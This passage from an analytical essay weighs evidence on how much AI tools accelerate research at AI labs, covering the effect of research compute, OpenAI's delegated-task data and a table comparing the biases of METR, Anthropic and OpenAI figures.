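If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the central figure falls from 5.5 to about 4.3. The data are therefore compatible with uplift close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, and with uplift higher than staff reported in October. The estimate is too broad to show whether the 12x figure is right.

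### The role of research compute

Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has reason to buy them more compute, which challenges the assumption that compute for experiments stays on its earlier trend. If this compute grows by the same factor as AI uplift, Greenblatt's rule assigns 55% of the credit to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

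This has a larger effect on Cotra's calculation than on METR's. If labour and compute matter equally and both rise 2.5-fold, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The same speedup with compute on its old path would require a labour uplift of about 6. Tadepalli's argument could therefore reconcile a doubling of progress with the modest uplift that Kwa inferred from code output.

The argument depends on research compute having grown faster than before, because steady growth was already contributing to the earlier rate of progress. METR ruled out only a change in training compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes spending on training and serving customers, so it doesn't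 show how much compute researchers had or whether that amount grew faster after October 2025.

Compute also gets harder to obtain as a company wants more of it. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a language model's summary of the post, Tadepalli assumes that each additional unit costs the same and acknowledges that this is probably false. If the cost rises steeply, the company buys less extra compute, and AI accounts for more of the speedup.

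In August, new security rules forced OpenAI's researchers to cut the compute allocated to its Astra models by 59% within a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. This shows that the company can redirect research compute quickly, but taking compute away from paying customers would be a harder decision.

Anthropic could largely resolve this by publishing how fast its research compute grew before and after October 2025. Estimated hours can't resolve it because they don't measure how much compute people used or why the company bought it.

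### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's reports cover several stages of research rather than giving a single total. In September, the company reported that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than lines of code changed, but OpenAI notes that available compute grew significantly over the same period, so AI may not be the main cause.

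Some of the September data don't depend on anyone's estimate of effort. Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Someone who gets an answer in five minutes instead of waiting until the afternoon may save several hours, but a judge model that reads merged code wouldn't count any of that time.

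The 46% success rate that OpenAI reported in November for delegated tasks of two to four hours depends on estimates of how long those tasks would take a human. OpenAI's September report, which sorted tasks the same way, describes the measure as "the estimated time a human would take to complete the task". It doesn't say who or what made the estimates, or how well they matched recorded time. A language model probably made them, since OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to estimate task length in its study of Codex users. An agent also judged whether the work had succeeded.

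If the estimates are double the true times, the 46% applies to tasks that take people one to two hours. This error would make agents look more capable than they are. The choice of tasks probably does the same, since researchers are more likely to delegate work they expect an agent to finish, and OpenAI's September analysis included only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The averages also hide large differences between types of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models.

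The time AI saves at a 46% success rate also depends on how long researchers spend writing instructions and checking results. Suppose they delegate 100 tasks that would each take 3 hours by hand, spend 20 minutes per task on instructions and checking, and then do the 54 failed tasks themselves. The total is 33 + 162 = 195 hours instead of 300, a time savings factor of about 1.5. If instructions and checking took an hour per task, the factor would be only about 1.15.

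People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for each workday of human labour in the research organization, but much of the agents' time may have gone to failed attempts or to work that people could have done faster.

### What agreement would show

The next table lists the main sources. The last column shows whether each result would probably be too high or too low as a measure of current uplift at an AI company.

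| Source | Quantity measured | Result | Main bias as a measure of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | time per task with AI | 19% longer | old tools: too low |
| METR's second round | time per task with AI | 18% less (returning developers), 4% less (new recruits) | missing people and tasks: too low |
| METR's pilot | speed with a newer model against an older one | 1.8 times as fast | leaves out the older model's help: too low |
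| Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms | change after firms adopted coding agents | 30% more lines, no clear rise in finished work | mostly ordinary firms and older models: too low |
| METR's transcripts | time savings factor | 2.1 to 11.6 | optional work and missing review time: too high |
| Epoch AI's Codex analysis | share of contributor-days above 24 estimated hours | 0.9% to 6.6% within a year | measures a tail of the distribution, not uplift: overstates growth |
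| Anthropic's code counts | lines merged per person | 8 times as many | longer code and optional work: too high |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | staff's own sense of speed | about 12 times as fast | memory, and a focus on coding: too high |
| OpenAI's task data | success on tasks estimated at two to four hours | 46% | selected tasks: too high |
| METR's assessment | rate of benchmark progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate | measures progress, not labour: too low |

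The sources with high results mostly overestimate and those with low results mostly underestimate, so the truth could easily lie between them. That doesn't justify averaging the figures, because they can measure different things. For example, a time savings factor of 3 and a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress are different quantities, and both figures can be correct.

Agreement between sources is most informative when their biases differ. Estimated hours, lines of code and staff survey results can all rise because people build more unneeded dashboards, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Benchmark progress doesn't share this bias, because those dashboards don't improve the next model. The estimates would have much stronger support if the hours, converted to uplift and then to progress, predicted the acceleration that benchmarks show.

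The prediction would have to use constants estimated without using the benchmark result, though. With a labour exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, an uplift of 4 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.1. Analysts who choose the exponent after seeing the benchmark result can make almost any reasonable estimate of uplift fit it.

Even a close match over time between benchmark scores and the amount of code merged wouldn't prove that AI-written code speeds up research. A better model scores higher on benchmarks and leads its users to merge more code, so both would rise even if all the extra code were useless.

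The order of events could help separate these explanations. Code that people write with one model can't change that model's score, but it can help improve the next one. A company could therefore measure how much estimated hours rose in the months after each new model became available to most of its staff. It could then check whether larger rises were followed by larger improvements in the next model, after accounting for compute. With only a few major models a year, a company would need several years of data, or data from other companies, to tell a real effect from chance.
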